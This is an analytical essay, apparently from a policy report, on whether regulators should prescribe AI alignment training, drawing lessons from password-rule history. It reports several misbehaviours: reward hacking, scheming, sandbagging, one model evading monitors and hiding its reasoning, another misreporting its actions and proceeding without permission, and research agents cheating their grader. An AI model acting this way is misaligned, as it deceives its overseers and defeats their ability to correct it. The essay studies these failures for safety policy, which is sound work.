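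Switching off password expiration is easy. One American administrator described changing a password policy as opening the settings page, editing a value and pressing save. Detecting compromised accounts, the safeguard that the BSI wanted in its place, takes more work. Of the 66 Germans who answered a question about such detection in 2023, 36 said their companies had technical checks and 25 said theirs did not. Those without checks mentioned a lack of time, money or staff, and tools that raised too many false alarms. Some companies may therefore have given up rotation without gaining any way to notice an intruder, though the survey found no clear link between having such checks and having dropped the rule.

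The American studies of websites and colleges do not show a comparable rate of change, because each collected data only once. Colleges with a one-year limit may have relaxed a 90-day rule after 2017, or may have had the same limit since the 1980s. In 2025, 76 of the 135 colleges still had a composition rule for at least some users.

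## Alignment training methods: what has been tested and what rules now ask for

Developers of advanced AI models are discussing common safety standards, but some of the methods those standards could require are still in early testing. Several of these methods are forms of *alignment training*, which is meant to make an AI system pursue the goals and keep to the limits its developers intend.

A large language model first learns to predict the next piece of text in a large collection of documents. Developers then shape its behavior by training it on examples of good answers or by using *reinforcement learning*. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, a grader (usually another program) scores the attempts, and training makes high-scoring behavior more likely. Alignment training uses the same methods. For example, a developer might reward a model for admitting that it failed a task.

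A grader can reward only what it can detect. If a model has to make a piece of software pass its tests, it can repair the software or tamper with the tests, and a grader that only counts passed tests rewards both. Researchers call the tampering reward hacking. They worry even more about *scheming*, in which an AI system covertly pursues goals its developers did not intend while appearing to comply. For example, a model might deliberately do badly on a test of dangerous abilities so that its developer won't restrict it.

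### Training a model against covert action

A standard could require developers to give a model written rules against covert action, such as never hiding a change from the user, and to train it to reason about those rules before it acts. Developers can test this by giving the model tasks where it could deceive and counting its covert actions before and after the training.

The count can mislead because of *evaluation awareness*, an AI system's recognition that it is being tested, which can make its test behavior unrepresentative. Suppose that covert action falls from 10% of test tasks to 0.5% after training, and that the model always behaves well when it recognizes a test. With these invented figures, two very different outcomes give the same result:

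| | Tests the model recognizes | Covert action when it sees no test | Measured rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0% | 10% | 10% |
| After, if the model became more honest | 0% | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| After, if it only became better at spotting tests | 95% | 10% | 0.5% |

In the last row, the training has achieved nothing outside the laboratory. Researchers can look for this by reading the *chain of thought*, the reasoning that many current models write out before they answer. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) points out that this reasoning can help developers notice when a test doesn't reflect how a model would behave in real use. But the reasoning helps only while it remains informative, so a standard has to address honesty training and readable reasoning together.

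OpenAI's latest models show how hard it is to credit a result to a particular training method. OpenAI reported in its *Safety overview* (2026) that GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, was better aligned than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for the more serious kinds of misaligned behavior. OpenAI had changed several things at once, including the mix of text Astra first learned from and the grading during reinforcement learning, so the comparison can't show which change helped. Astra's reasoning also reveals less than Sol's did. If the flagging system relied on that reasoning, some of the drop could come from misbehavior it missed.

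The improvement didn't carry over to the next version. Later that month OpenAI canceled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra because it had done worse than Astra in alignment tests. According to the Wall Street Journal interview that Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the model was not always honest about which actions it had taken, and it pushed ahead with tasks without asking permission. OpenAI's tests caught this, but a standard that approved a training method once, based on one model's results, could not detect such a reversal.

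### Automated researchers and ten alignment failures

Chen, Wen and Kirchner ran a more controlled study of alignment training, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (August 2026). They set AI agents to work on ten problems, including deception, reward hacking and sycophancy (agreeing with a user's false belief). Two of the three authors were affiliated with Anthropic, which makes Claude Opus 4.8, the model the agents ran on.

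Five agents worked on each problem in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent searched the literature, proposed a training method, and wrote a short paper about it before seeing any results. It then trained a small open model for about 30 minutes on one graphics processor. A separate program tested the trained model on three to five safety benchmarks and rejected it if it had clearly become worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions. The agents were not allowed to copy answers from a more capable model.

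The score for each benchmark was the share of the possible improvement that the training achieved:

closed fraction = (score after training − score before) / (perfect score − score before)

If a model improves from 0.6 to 0.8 on a benchmark where 1 is perfect, the fraction is 0.2 / 0.4, or one half. Chen and colleagues combined the fractions with a geometric mean, which multiplies the n fractions and takes the nth root. The ordinary average of 0.9, 0.6 and 0 is 0.5, but their geometric mean is 0. So an agent couldn't score well by fixing deception in one kind of test and ignoring it in another.

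For all ten problems, the leading method also beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The selected methods still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. They also reduced the unwanted behavior in nearly all comparisons using simulated conversations designed to provoke it. However, when agents trained against only one benchmark, the improvement did not generalize, which suggests that a single test is not enough to certify a method.

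The agents settled on different methods for different problems. For sycophancy, 98% of the proposals trained the model on better answers that it had generated itself. For power seeking, 95% trained it on pairs of answers, one preferred to the other. On two problems, the agents began with one type of training and switched when another worked better, which a standard based on their first choice would have hindered.

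Chen and colleagues also compared the agents with 28 researchers who had published on these problems. The best automated method beat the best human idea on all seven problems for which the researchers submitted ideas. The comparison favored the agents, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge. The researchers had up to eight hours and couldn't revise an idea after seeing how it performed, whereas the automated result was the best of roughly 150 attempts.

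A further experiment was closer to how companies build their products. An agent running on Claude Sonnet 5 wrote training data for an early version of the more capable Opus 4.8, which had not yet had most of Anthropic's alignment training. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, the agent had brought the early version to an alignment score of 65%, compared with 72% for the released version, using only about 2,400 examples. Chen and colleagues rejected any solution that made the model better at recognizing tests, which addresses part of the problem shown in the table of invented figures. They did not test whether the gains would survive the extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks that frontier developers do.

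A monitor found agents cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly by resubmitting an unchanged model in the hope of getting a higher score by chance. One reasoned that "it's just a lottery on a fixed-quality model". Ten copied a benchmark's format, and eight tried to mislead the program that reviewed their plans (some did more than one of these). None of the cheating attempts became a reported method, but Chen and colleagues note that their agents weren't trying very hard to avoid detection.

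All ten problems already had public tests. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue that research people can't easily check could contain systematic errors that neither humans nor agents notice, even if no agent sabotages the work and a solution exists. Developers would then believe they had aligned a model when they hadn't. Scheming is a natural candidate for this kind of error, because a successful schemer looks the same as an honest model.

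### Keeping the written reasoning out of the reward

A standard could also require that the grader score the model's answers and actions but not the chain of thought that led to them.

Korbak and colleagues report that misbehaving models often write things like "Let's hack" in their reasoning. If a model does this while tampering with software tests, a monitor that reads the reasoning can catch it. If the developer also lowers the reward for such statements, the model can raise its score either by no longer tampering or by no longer writing about it. Training doesn't distinguish between the two, and if the model only learns to stop writing about it, the developer loses the warning while the tampering continues.

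Korbak and colleagues, some 40 researchers from the main AI companies, institutes and universities, give two reasons why a model's written reasoning is informative. The first is that hard tasks require it. In a Transformer, the design behind nearly all leading models, information passes through a fixed number of layers for each word. A long series of dependent steps doesn't fit into one pass, so the model has to write down intermediate results and read them back. The second is that models learned from human writing and tend to reason in ordinary language even when they could manage without it. The first reason is a firmer basis for monitoring, but it applies only to hard tasks, and some harmful actions are not hard.

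In 2025, Bowen Baker and others at OpenAI published experiments on how training affects a model's reasoning. Korbak and colleagues rely on these experiments but interpret them cautiously, concluding that directly shaping the reasoning "might" make it reflect the model's decisions less faithfully. They say nobody yet knows how much pressure, or what kind, a developer can apply before monitoring becomes less effective.

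The practice is also hard to define. The same parts of a model produce its reasoning and its answers, so rewarding pleasant answers can make the reasoning more pleasant too. People who rate answers may see the reasoning and let it affect their ratings. A developer might use a monitor only to find tasks that a model can cheat on, then repair those tasks and train again. Over many rounds, this could favor models whose cheating the monitor misses, even though no grader has read the reasoning.

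Korbak and colleagues therefore did not recommend a ban. They thought it plausible, though far from clear, that training on the reasoning could make models much safer, in which case a developer might reasonably accept a small loss of monitorability (how reliably a monitor can identify what a model is doing, such as whether it will cause harm). They asked developers to measure monitorability, publish the results, and consider them when deciding whether to train or release a model.

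This requires an accepted measure. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) describes efficient measurement as an open problem and proposes easily measured proxies for two parts of monitorability: legibility (whether a reader can follow the reasoning) and coverage (whether it includes the steps that led to the answer).

### Less informative reasoning in GPT-6 Astra

In March 2026 OpenAI published *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good*. A model that can't control what it writes in its reasoning will have trouble hiding anything there. Six months later, Forkast reported from Astra's system card, the safety document that accompanies a release, that the score for this kind of control had risen from 16.1% in Sol to 60.9% in Astra. Forkast called the rise an improvement, but it makes the model's reasoning harder to monitor.

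According to the system card passages in *Astra is hard to monitor*, OpenAI tested Astra under two kinds of conditions. In ordinary tests, OpenAI did nothing to influence what the model revealed, and Astra's reasoning contained less incriminating information about its misbehavior than that of earlier models. The system card describes this as a "substantial decrease", as quoted in The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*. In adversarial tests, OpenAI pushed Astra to evade its monitors. Astra could underperform on purpose without detection, and on certain sabotage tasks it sometimes got past the company's internal monitors.

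OpenAI found no sign that Astra hides messages inside innocent-looking text, so evasion may be largely limited to tasks that need little reasoning. The most alarming results also come from tests in which OpenAI told the model to evade monitoring, so they don't show that it would do so without being told to. In the ordinary tests, nobody had asked Astra to conceal anything, so those results are harder to dismiss.

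Astra's case doesn't show whether keeping the reasoning out of the reward works. OpenAI says in its overview that preserving monitorability is a core goal of its research, but doesn't say there whether any grader saw Astra's reasoning during training. The decline could also have other causes. Astra uses a looped Transformer, which passes information through some layers repeatedly, so it can do more reasoning without writing it down. Korbak and colleagues warned about such designs in 2025. The experts interviewed by Fortune (2026) were more worried about the precedent than about Astra's own reasoning. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, that others might go further even if OpenAI didn't, and urged him to lead work on an industry standard.

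In November, Pachocki and colleagues (2026) examined the possible causes in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* They measured how well models reason without writing anything down and how well they control what they write. Models that were better at predicting text reasoned better without writing, as did models with some design changes. Reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models could increase models' control over their written reasoning. The researchers acknowledge that both measures are imperfect stand-ins for monitorability, but they expect models to become harder to monitor as they become more capable.

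If they are right, a rule about what the grader sees would address only one cause of the decline. A developer could follow it fully and still become less able to see the model's reasoning because of a new design, different training text, or a more capable model.

### What the current texts require

The most detailed requirements for alignment training come from guidelines that a company, OpenAI, wrote for itself. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, says that structured safety documentation "should be required" before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. OpenAI's stated aspiration is for developers to write a *safety case*, a structured argument about a system's risks, backed by evidence, of the kind used in aviation and nuclear power.

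Bu Shuqing's article *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则* ("OpenAI publishes AI training safety guidelines"), on the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn, summarizes the guidelines. Under them, a safety case should cover alignment training, isolation of the model, and monitoring. For alignment training, developers should review training data with both software and people, adjust graders, fix tasks that reward cheating, and track whether the model recognizes tests and changes its behavior. Another team member then writes a report looking for weaknesses in the safety case, and any senior leader who reviews it can veto the run.

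These instructions concern training but leave the developer to decide which data to use and what to reward. By 18 November, OpenAI had said in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that it had introduced safety cases and was evaluating monitorability during training. It also said that it relies heavily on isolating models during research because "we cannot yet fully rely on alignment to prevent harm".

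OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump on 29 September. Mint's *Sam Altman joins OpenAI’s chief scientist Jakub Pachocki* describes the accord as a self-regulatory framework with four layers of oversight, and reports that Trump called it "morally binding" rather than legally enforceable.

OpenAI has presented one set of outside audits as fulfilling its commitments under the accord. Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that the company signed agreements with four organizations on 16 November. One of them, Apollo Research, is to spend four months examining claims including that "Training did not incentivize subversion" and that monitors could detect the reasoning behind any subversion. This would directly test whether alignment training worked. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential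 material from its two reports, but not to remove a finding simply because it is unfavorable. Mowshowitz welcomed the audits but objected that they fell short of OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman's earlier promise to give evaluators the same access as employees.

On 30 November, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* proposed common limits on how capable AI systems may become. Developers would have to show that their safeguards were sufficient before crossing each limit. Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reports that the first limit would depend on whether developers can reliably monitor a model's behavior. Developers could satisfy it with any training method that let them monitor the model well enough.

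The limits would rest partly on *perplexity*, a measure of how well a model predicts text. If a model gives every correct next word a probability of one in eight, its perplexity is 8, the same as for a random pick among eight equally likely words (3 bits of entropy). Lower perplexity means better prediction. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports several problems with the measure, some of which Pachocki acknowledges. Values from different laboratories are hard to compare, and perplexity doesn't capture gains from step-by-step reasoning. Outsiders can't verify OpenAI's published figures because those figures come from its internal code. OpenAI left open who would enforce the limits.

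Binding laws also exist, but they regulate risk management rather than training methods. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and to report serious safety incidents. The European Union's AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks, and they can show that they comply by following a voluntary code of practice. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers both laws. It applies to the company's released models and, in some cases, to models used internally that might get around human oversight.

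| Text | Legal force | What it asks for |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's training guidelines | None; company policy | Checks on data, graders and tasks; internal review; disclosure after serious incidents |
| White House accord | None | Oversight |
| OpenAI's November proposal | None; not adopted | An outcome: enough monitorability to cross a limit |
| California's act | Binding | Disclosure and incident reports |
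| EU AI Act | Binding | Risk assessment and reduction |
| EU code of practice | Voluntary | Ways to show compliance with the act |

More obligations may follow. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (Lehane, 2026), OpenAI's head of global affairs called for mandatory national safety requirements that depend on a model's capabilities, and for state laws until Congress acts. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic also plan to set up a standards body by early 2027, tentatively named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI.

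## What the password case supports about prescribing alignment training

People who study cybersecurity have suggested that its history holds lessons for AI. Baker, in *Learning from other Domains to Advance AI Evaluation and Testing*, writes that many experts wanted to secure computers by setting standards and testing systems against them. He calls the result at best a partial success and thinks we may learn a lot from its failures about how AI safety standards will fare. Choi (2025), in *NIST's Software Un-Standards*, reports that NIST spent much of the 1970s and 1980s writing uniform federal computing standards, nearly all of which have since been withdrawn. NIST's newer frameworks for cybersecurity and AI are voluntary and avoid concrete metrics. Choi warns lawmakers not to expect a federal standard to settle what safe software or safe AI requires.

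Baker and Choi discuss standards in general. The narrower comparison below, between password rules and required alignment training, is an inference from the evidence on each and is less certain than that evidence.

*From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) shows what such a requirement might look like: "models must be fine-tuned using reinforcement learning from human feedback", meaning training that rewards a model for answers that people rate highly. The paper uses this to illustrate a specific rule, without recommending it, and current laws regulate how developers manage risk rather than how they train models. But the example has the same form as a password composition rule, because it names a practice whose benefit is assumed.

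### Five points of comparison

| | Password rules | Required alignment training | Does the likeness hold? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proxy for the outcome | Estimated bits of entropy | Scores on behavior tests | Yes |
| Adaptation | Users make the smallest change that passes | Models learn to pass the test | Yes, and the AI version may be worse |
| Who bears the cost | Users | Developers, and the public if the method fails | Only partly |
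| Ease of checking | An auditor reads a setting | An auditor confirms that training took place | Yes, for most methods |
| Speed of withdrawal | 13 years from NIST's credit for composition rules to its advice against them | Unknown | Uncertain |

A test score is better evidence than NIST's 6-bit bonus was, because it comes from observing the model's behavior, but it is still a proxy. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2025) compares AI tests with car crash tests. Engineers know which factors matter in a crash, so they can infer that a car that protects its passengers at 100 km/h should also protect them at any lower speed. Nobody has a comparable theory of AI models, so good behavior on one set of tasks guarantees little about behavior on another. The test may also measure the wrong thing. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) cites a systematic study by Ren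 and others, which found that many tests of harmlessness mostly reflected how capable a model was. A rule based on such a test would reward developers for making their models more capable.

Adaptation to prescribed rules could be a worse problem in AI training than it was with passwords. Someone who changed `tar!heel1` to `tar!heel2` wasn't trying to fool a researcher, and anyone who attacked the new password could see it was weak. Training favors whatever raises a model's score, which can include recognizing the test. That would undermine both the result of the training and the test used to measure it. Developers can adapt too. Schuett and colleagues warn that specific rules encourage a box-ticking attitude, and a developer under pressure could do the least training that satisfies the wording.

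The comparison is weakest on who bears the burden of compliance. Password rules wasted users' time and annoyed them, but rule-makers hardly noticed. A developer required to use a particular training method pays for the computing power itself, and it has lawyers and lobbyists to make its complaints heard. Regulators should therefore hear about a wasteful requirement much sooner. The complaints would be hard to interpret, though, because a developer has the same reason to object to an expensive method that works. Companies sometimes even ask for rules. Ciaran Martin, the former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, recalls in Microsoft Research's *AI Testing and Evaluation* that around 2018 British telecom companies wanted the government's security requests put on a legal footing, because their boards kept asking whether competitors had to do the same. A developer might likewise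 support requiring a useless method that it already uses and its rivals don't. If the method fails, much of the harm could fall on people outside the company.

In both fields, checking that an organization followed a practice doesn't show that the practice worked. Choi quotes David Thaw's 2013 observation that professionals and regulators judge security by whether organizations follow certain practices, "not whether those practices are effective". Thaw blamed this partly on the difficulty of measuring attacks that didn't happen. An auditor could confirm from a developer's records that it had used human feedback, but a few hundred careless ratings would also satisfy the sentence that Schuett and colleagues quote. More precise wording helps up to a point. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) recommends specifying measurable properties, such as how quickly a monitor detects a problem and how often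 it raises false alarms. But in SecurityWeek's *Timeless Compliance*, Matt Honea, a security chief at an AI company, points out that a statement about a model's behavior is out of date as soon as the model version changes.

It is unclear how fast a regulator could withdraw a bad training rule. According to Choi, NIST once estimated that a new computing standard took an average of three years to develop internally and five with an outside industry group. AI capabilities shift significantly every few months, according to *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026). A rule also becomes harder to drop once other laws depend on it. Choi describes a 2018 Ohio law that shields businesses from data breach liability if they have suitable controls, such as those in NIST's cybersecurity framework. If a required training method came with a similar shield, a developer that no longer trusted the method would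 still have a good legal reason to use it.

### Where the cases differ

Password rules spread to a huge number of organizations. California's law on frontier AI will apply in practice to only five developers, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft, according to Stanford Law School's *California's Disclosure Gambit*. A regulator could talk to all five before changing a rule and find out within weeks whether they had stopped following the old one. It also would not have to write one rule for organizations as different as a bank and a corner shop. Martin says that British guidance used to tell small businesses with barely enough money to get by that they needed defenses fit for a nation-state.

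Having few developers also makes it easier to apply a rule to the right companies, which may matter as much as what the rule requires. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025) presents a mathematical model in which one company builds a general-purpose AI system, another adapts it for a particular use, and they bargain over the revenue. In the model, weak safety rules that apply only to the adapting company can backfire. Suitable standards for both companies can improve both safety and performance compared with no regulation. The result is theoretical and doesn't concern training methods, but it is a reason not to assume that a weak or partial rule is at least harmless.

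The drawback of having five developers is that a rule could easily cover them all, leaving researchers no leading model without the required training for comparison. The password studies at North Carolina and Carnegie Mellon had the same problem.

An AI developer can copy a partly trained model, give one copy the extra training and test both. Password researchers had no equivalent, because the same person can't choose a first password twice, once under each policy. Comparing copies this way could produce in months the kind of evidence that took decades to arrive for passwords. However, these comparisons are expensive for the largest models, and results from small ones may not carry over. Chen and colleagues' methods did carry over to somewhat larger models, but those were still far from a frontier model that has been through all its later training.

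Waiting could also do more damage than it did with passwords. Most people can recover from a stolen password, but some of the harms that worry AI researchers would be permanent. A good record so far offers limited reassurance. Casper and colleagues give the example of the space shuttle Challenger, where engineers neglected warnings before the tenth launch partly because the first nine had succeeded. Martin gives a more hopeful reason to act early. He says the internet grew up without much thought for security, but governments can set standards for newer technologies from the start.

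The severity of the harm is a strong reason to act, but a much weaker reason to require a particular method. It makes delay worse if the method works, but it also makes false confidence worse if the method doesn't work, because a developer might release a model that it would otherwise have held back.

A deceptive model could hide the outcome of its training, which is the hardest difference from the password case to deal with. Once the RockYou file was public, anyone could measure how weak the passwords were, and the users couldn't make them look stronger. A scheming model that recognizes tests could pass every one of them, and there may be no equivalent of the leaked file until the model has done harm. Evidence about sycophancy or reward hacking may arrive quickly, but evidence about scheming could take much longer or never become decisive.

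### A security measure that held up

Salted password hashing shows that rule-makers need not always wait for a trial. Morris and Thompson justified the salt in 1979 by calculating how much work it would add for an attacker, rather than comparing break-ins at sites with and without it. The measure has held up so well that NIST still requires it.

Suppose a thief steals 10,000 password hashes and wants to know who chose `Password1!`. Without salts, the thief hashes that guess once and compares the result with the whole file. If every account has a different salt, the thief has to hash the guess 10,000 times. (Salting does much less for a single targeted account.)

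Unlike NIST's entropy estimates, this calculation held up, because it doesn't depend on what users do. The computer adds the salt, and users can't undo it by choosing a weak password. The speed of the hash did become outdated, so a standard that permanently fixed it at the 1979 level would have become a bad one.

Waiting for a trial of salting would have been a mistake. North Carolina's password file still had no salts three decades after Morris and Thompson described them, so a mandate might well have helped there.

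The important question about an untested measure is therefore whether its benefit depends on how the people or systems under it respond. For alignment training it nearly always does, because the training is meant to change how a model behaves. This applies even to keeping a model's reasoning away from the grader. An engineer can check in the code what the grader receives, much as with salting, but the hoped-for benefit is that the reasoning stays informative, and that depends on how the model responds to the rest of its training. Salting is therefore a good argument for some untested security rules, but a much weaker one for prescribing a training method.

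Neither example shows how often untested rules fail, because each was chosen for its outcome. Password rules are a famous cautionary tale because they failed, and salting appears here because it succeeded. Studying one failure in detail wouldn't reveal whether 10 or 90 out of 100 untested rules turned out badly. To estimate the rate, a researcher would have to list the security rules adopted without trials in some period, before looking at the results, and then count the failures. The password case shows that a plausible rule can survive for decades without good evidence, but not that a rule about alignment training probably would.

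### Whether to act before the evidence

AI policy researchers also disagree about how much evidence a rule needs. Bommasani, Arora and colleagues wrote *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy* (2024) during the debate over SB 1047, a Californian AI safety bill that the governor later vetoed. They argued that "highly committal policy" should require a high standard of evidence about the risks, and that significant legislation without a clear understanding of those risks might do more harm than good. In the meantime, they wanted more research, more transparency from developers, and monitoring of harm after release. They also proposed a blueprint that would match possible conditions, such as a model gaining a specific capability, with policy responses, so that people who disagree about what will happen could still agree on how to respond.

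Casper and colleagues reply that a high standard of evidence can stop governments from getting the evidence. Developers choose what to disclose, and some harms are much harder to measure than others. Tobacco and fossil fuel companies called for more research for years in order to delay regulation. Casper and colleagues also object that five of the 17 people who signed the 2024 article had ties to for-profit companies that the article did not disclose. The article later added a note that several of them had unlisted affiliations, without details. Those ties are worth knowing about, but they don't show that the argument is wrong.

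Casper and colleagues base their own proposal on the distinction between *substantive regulation*, which limits what developers can do with their AI systems, and *process regulation*, which limits how they do it. In the food industry, banning an ingredient is substantive regulation, and requiring a nutrition label is process regulation. They accept that limited knowledge can justify postponing substantive regulation, but they consider it a reason to hurry with process regulation, which produces information at a low cost. They list 15 process measures, including model registration, external risk assessments, incident reports and whistleblower protection.

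A compulsory training method is process regulation by Casper and colleagues' definition, since it concerns how developers build a model. But it is more like a compulsory recipe than a nutrition label, because it can be expensive to follow and gives the public no information about the finished model. None of their 15 measures prescribes a way of training, and their reasons for acting early don't extend to a measure that does.

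The position of Bommasani and colleagues also has a gap. Their high standard is for evidence of risks, and nobody in 2004 doubted that attackers guessed passwords, but NIST lacked evidence that composition rules were a good remedy. They do say that policy should rest on an understanding of how to mitigate risks, but the composition rule would have passed the demanding test they set. They also want researchers to look beyond "today's alignment approaches", which is hard to reconcile with making one of those approaches compulsory.

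The password case supports extending Bommasani and colleagues' caution about risks to remedies, such as a required training method. It also supports Casper and colleagues' position on compulsory disclosure. Even NIST's own administrators wouldn't share password data, so an agency that waits for others to volunteer evidence may wait a long time.

Schuett and colleagues suggest that, in the meantime, governments begin with broad principles, have regulators and outsiders closely oversee how developers meet them, and move toward specific rules as knowledge improves. They base this on several assumptions, including that many safety practices are still new and that regulators are better at judging a company's practices than at writing detailed rules. They say anyone who rejects those assumptions may have reason to prefer more rules from the start.

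A related option is to require safety cases, which leave the choice of practices to developers. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) argues that specific rules may go out of date and lock in inferior practices, but that they are easier for outsiders to scrutinize because they are usually public, clear and short.

Broad principles can also turn into bad rules. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* notes that a standard that refers only to "best practices" gives little guidance to users or auditors. The international code's advice to change passwords at "regular intervals" had the same weakness. If a law requires "state-of-the-art alignment training", auditors will need a definition, and they could easily adopt the largest developer's practices from the previous year.

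### A worked example

Whether to prescribe a method now depends partly on how quickly a regulator could correct a mistake. Suppose, in an invented example, that a training method has a 60% chance of being worth +1 a year for ten years and a 40% chance of doing harm, worth −1 a year, over the same period. A decisive test would take one year.

If the regulator waits for the test, it loses the first year and then requires the method only if it works, so the expected value is 0.6 × 9 = 5.4.

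If the regulator requires the method now, a good method provides all ten years of benefit. A bad one does harm until the regulator withdraws it after r years. The expected value is (0.6 × 10) − (0.4 × r), or 6 − 0.4r.

| Years until a bad rule is withdrawn | Value of prescribing now | Value of waiting |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5.8 | 5.4 |
| 1.5 | 5.4 | 5.4 |
| 3 | 4.8 | 5.4 |
| 5 | 4.0 | 5.4 |
| 10 (never withdrawn) | 2.0 | 5.4 |

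Prescribing now is better only if the regulator would withdraw a bad rule in less than a year and a half, which leaves it six months to act after the test ends. If withdrawing a standard took as long as NIST said it took to write one, waiting would be clearly better.

Suppose the decisive test takes three years. Waiting is then worth only 0.6 × 7 = 4.2, and prescribing now is better if a bad rule would last less than four and a half years. With these odds, prescribing now is better whenever a bad rule would last less than one and a half times as long as the wait for the test.

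If no decisive test ever comes, as might happen with scheming, a regulator that waits for one gets nothing, while prescribing the method for all ten years has an expected value of 2. So ignorance alone is not a reason to wait. But that result depends entirely on the 60%, which nobody can check in this situation, and at 45% the expected value falls to −1.

The regulator also has a middle option, in which half the developers use the method during a one-year test. If the effects are proportional, the expected gain in that year is 0.5 × (0.6 − 0.4) = 0.1, which brings the total to 5.5, slightly better than waiting. More importantly, the other half provide the comparison group that password researchers usually lacked.

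### What to put in a rule

If a government does decide to require a training method, the password case suggests some inexpensive precautions.

A rule about alignment training should state its caveats in the requirement itself, so that they don't get lost as NIST's warnings about its entropy estimates did. It could name the kinds of model and misbehavior for which researchers have tested the method, and apply only to those. An auditor would then have to check whether those conditions hold, as well as whether the developer used the method.

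A rule that prescribes a training method should also require data on outcomes. SANS's *The Debate Around Password Rotation Policies* quotes Microsoft's 2019 argument that password expiration does nothing to contain a break-in because criminals almost always use stolen credentials at once. Rotation rules should have required organizations to record how quickly intruders used stolen passwords. The equivalent data for a training method would be results for models trained with and without it, on tests the developer hadn't seen, and reports of misbehavior in actual use. Honea would keep a question in a compliance review only if a bad answer would change a decision, and regulators could apply the same standard to the data they demand.

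Developers should be able to use another method if they can show that it works at least as well. This would preserve some variety among the five companies and let a better method replace the required one without a new law. It would also create a loophole if the tests are weak, so developers shouldn't choose the tests.

Finally, the rule needs a fixed review date. *AI Security Priorities* calls for regular review, but a review that an agency can postpone offers little protection, as NIST's limited update of 2013 showed. A stronger version would have the rule lapse unless the regulator renews it and publishes its evidence. In the example with a one-year test, the date would have to fall within 18 months. However, companies could lobby to let a good rule lapse each time it came up for renewal. That risk is greatest for methods against scheming, where the regulator may have little evidence that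 the rule is working.
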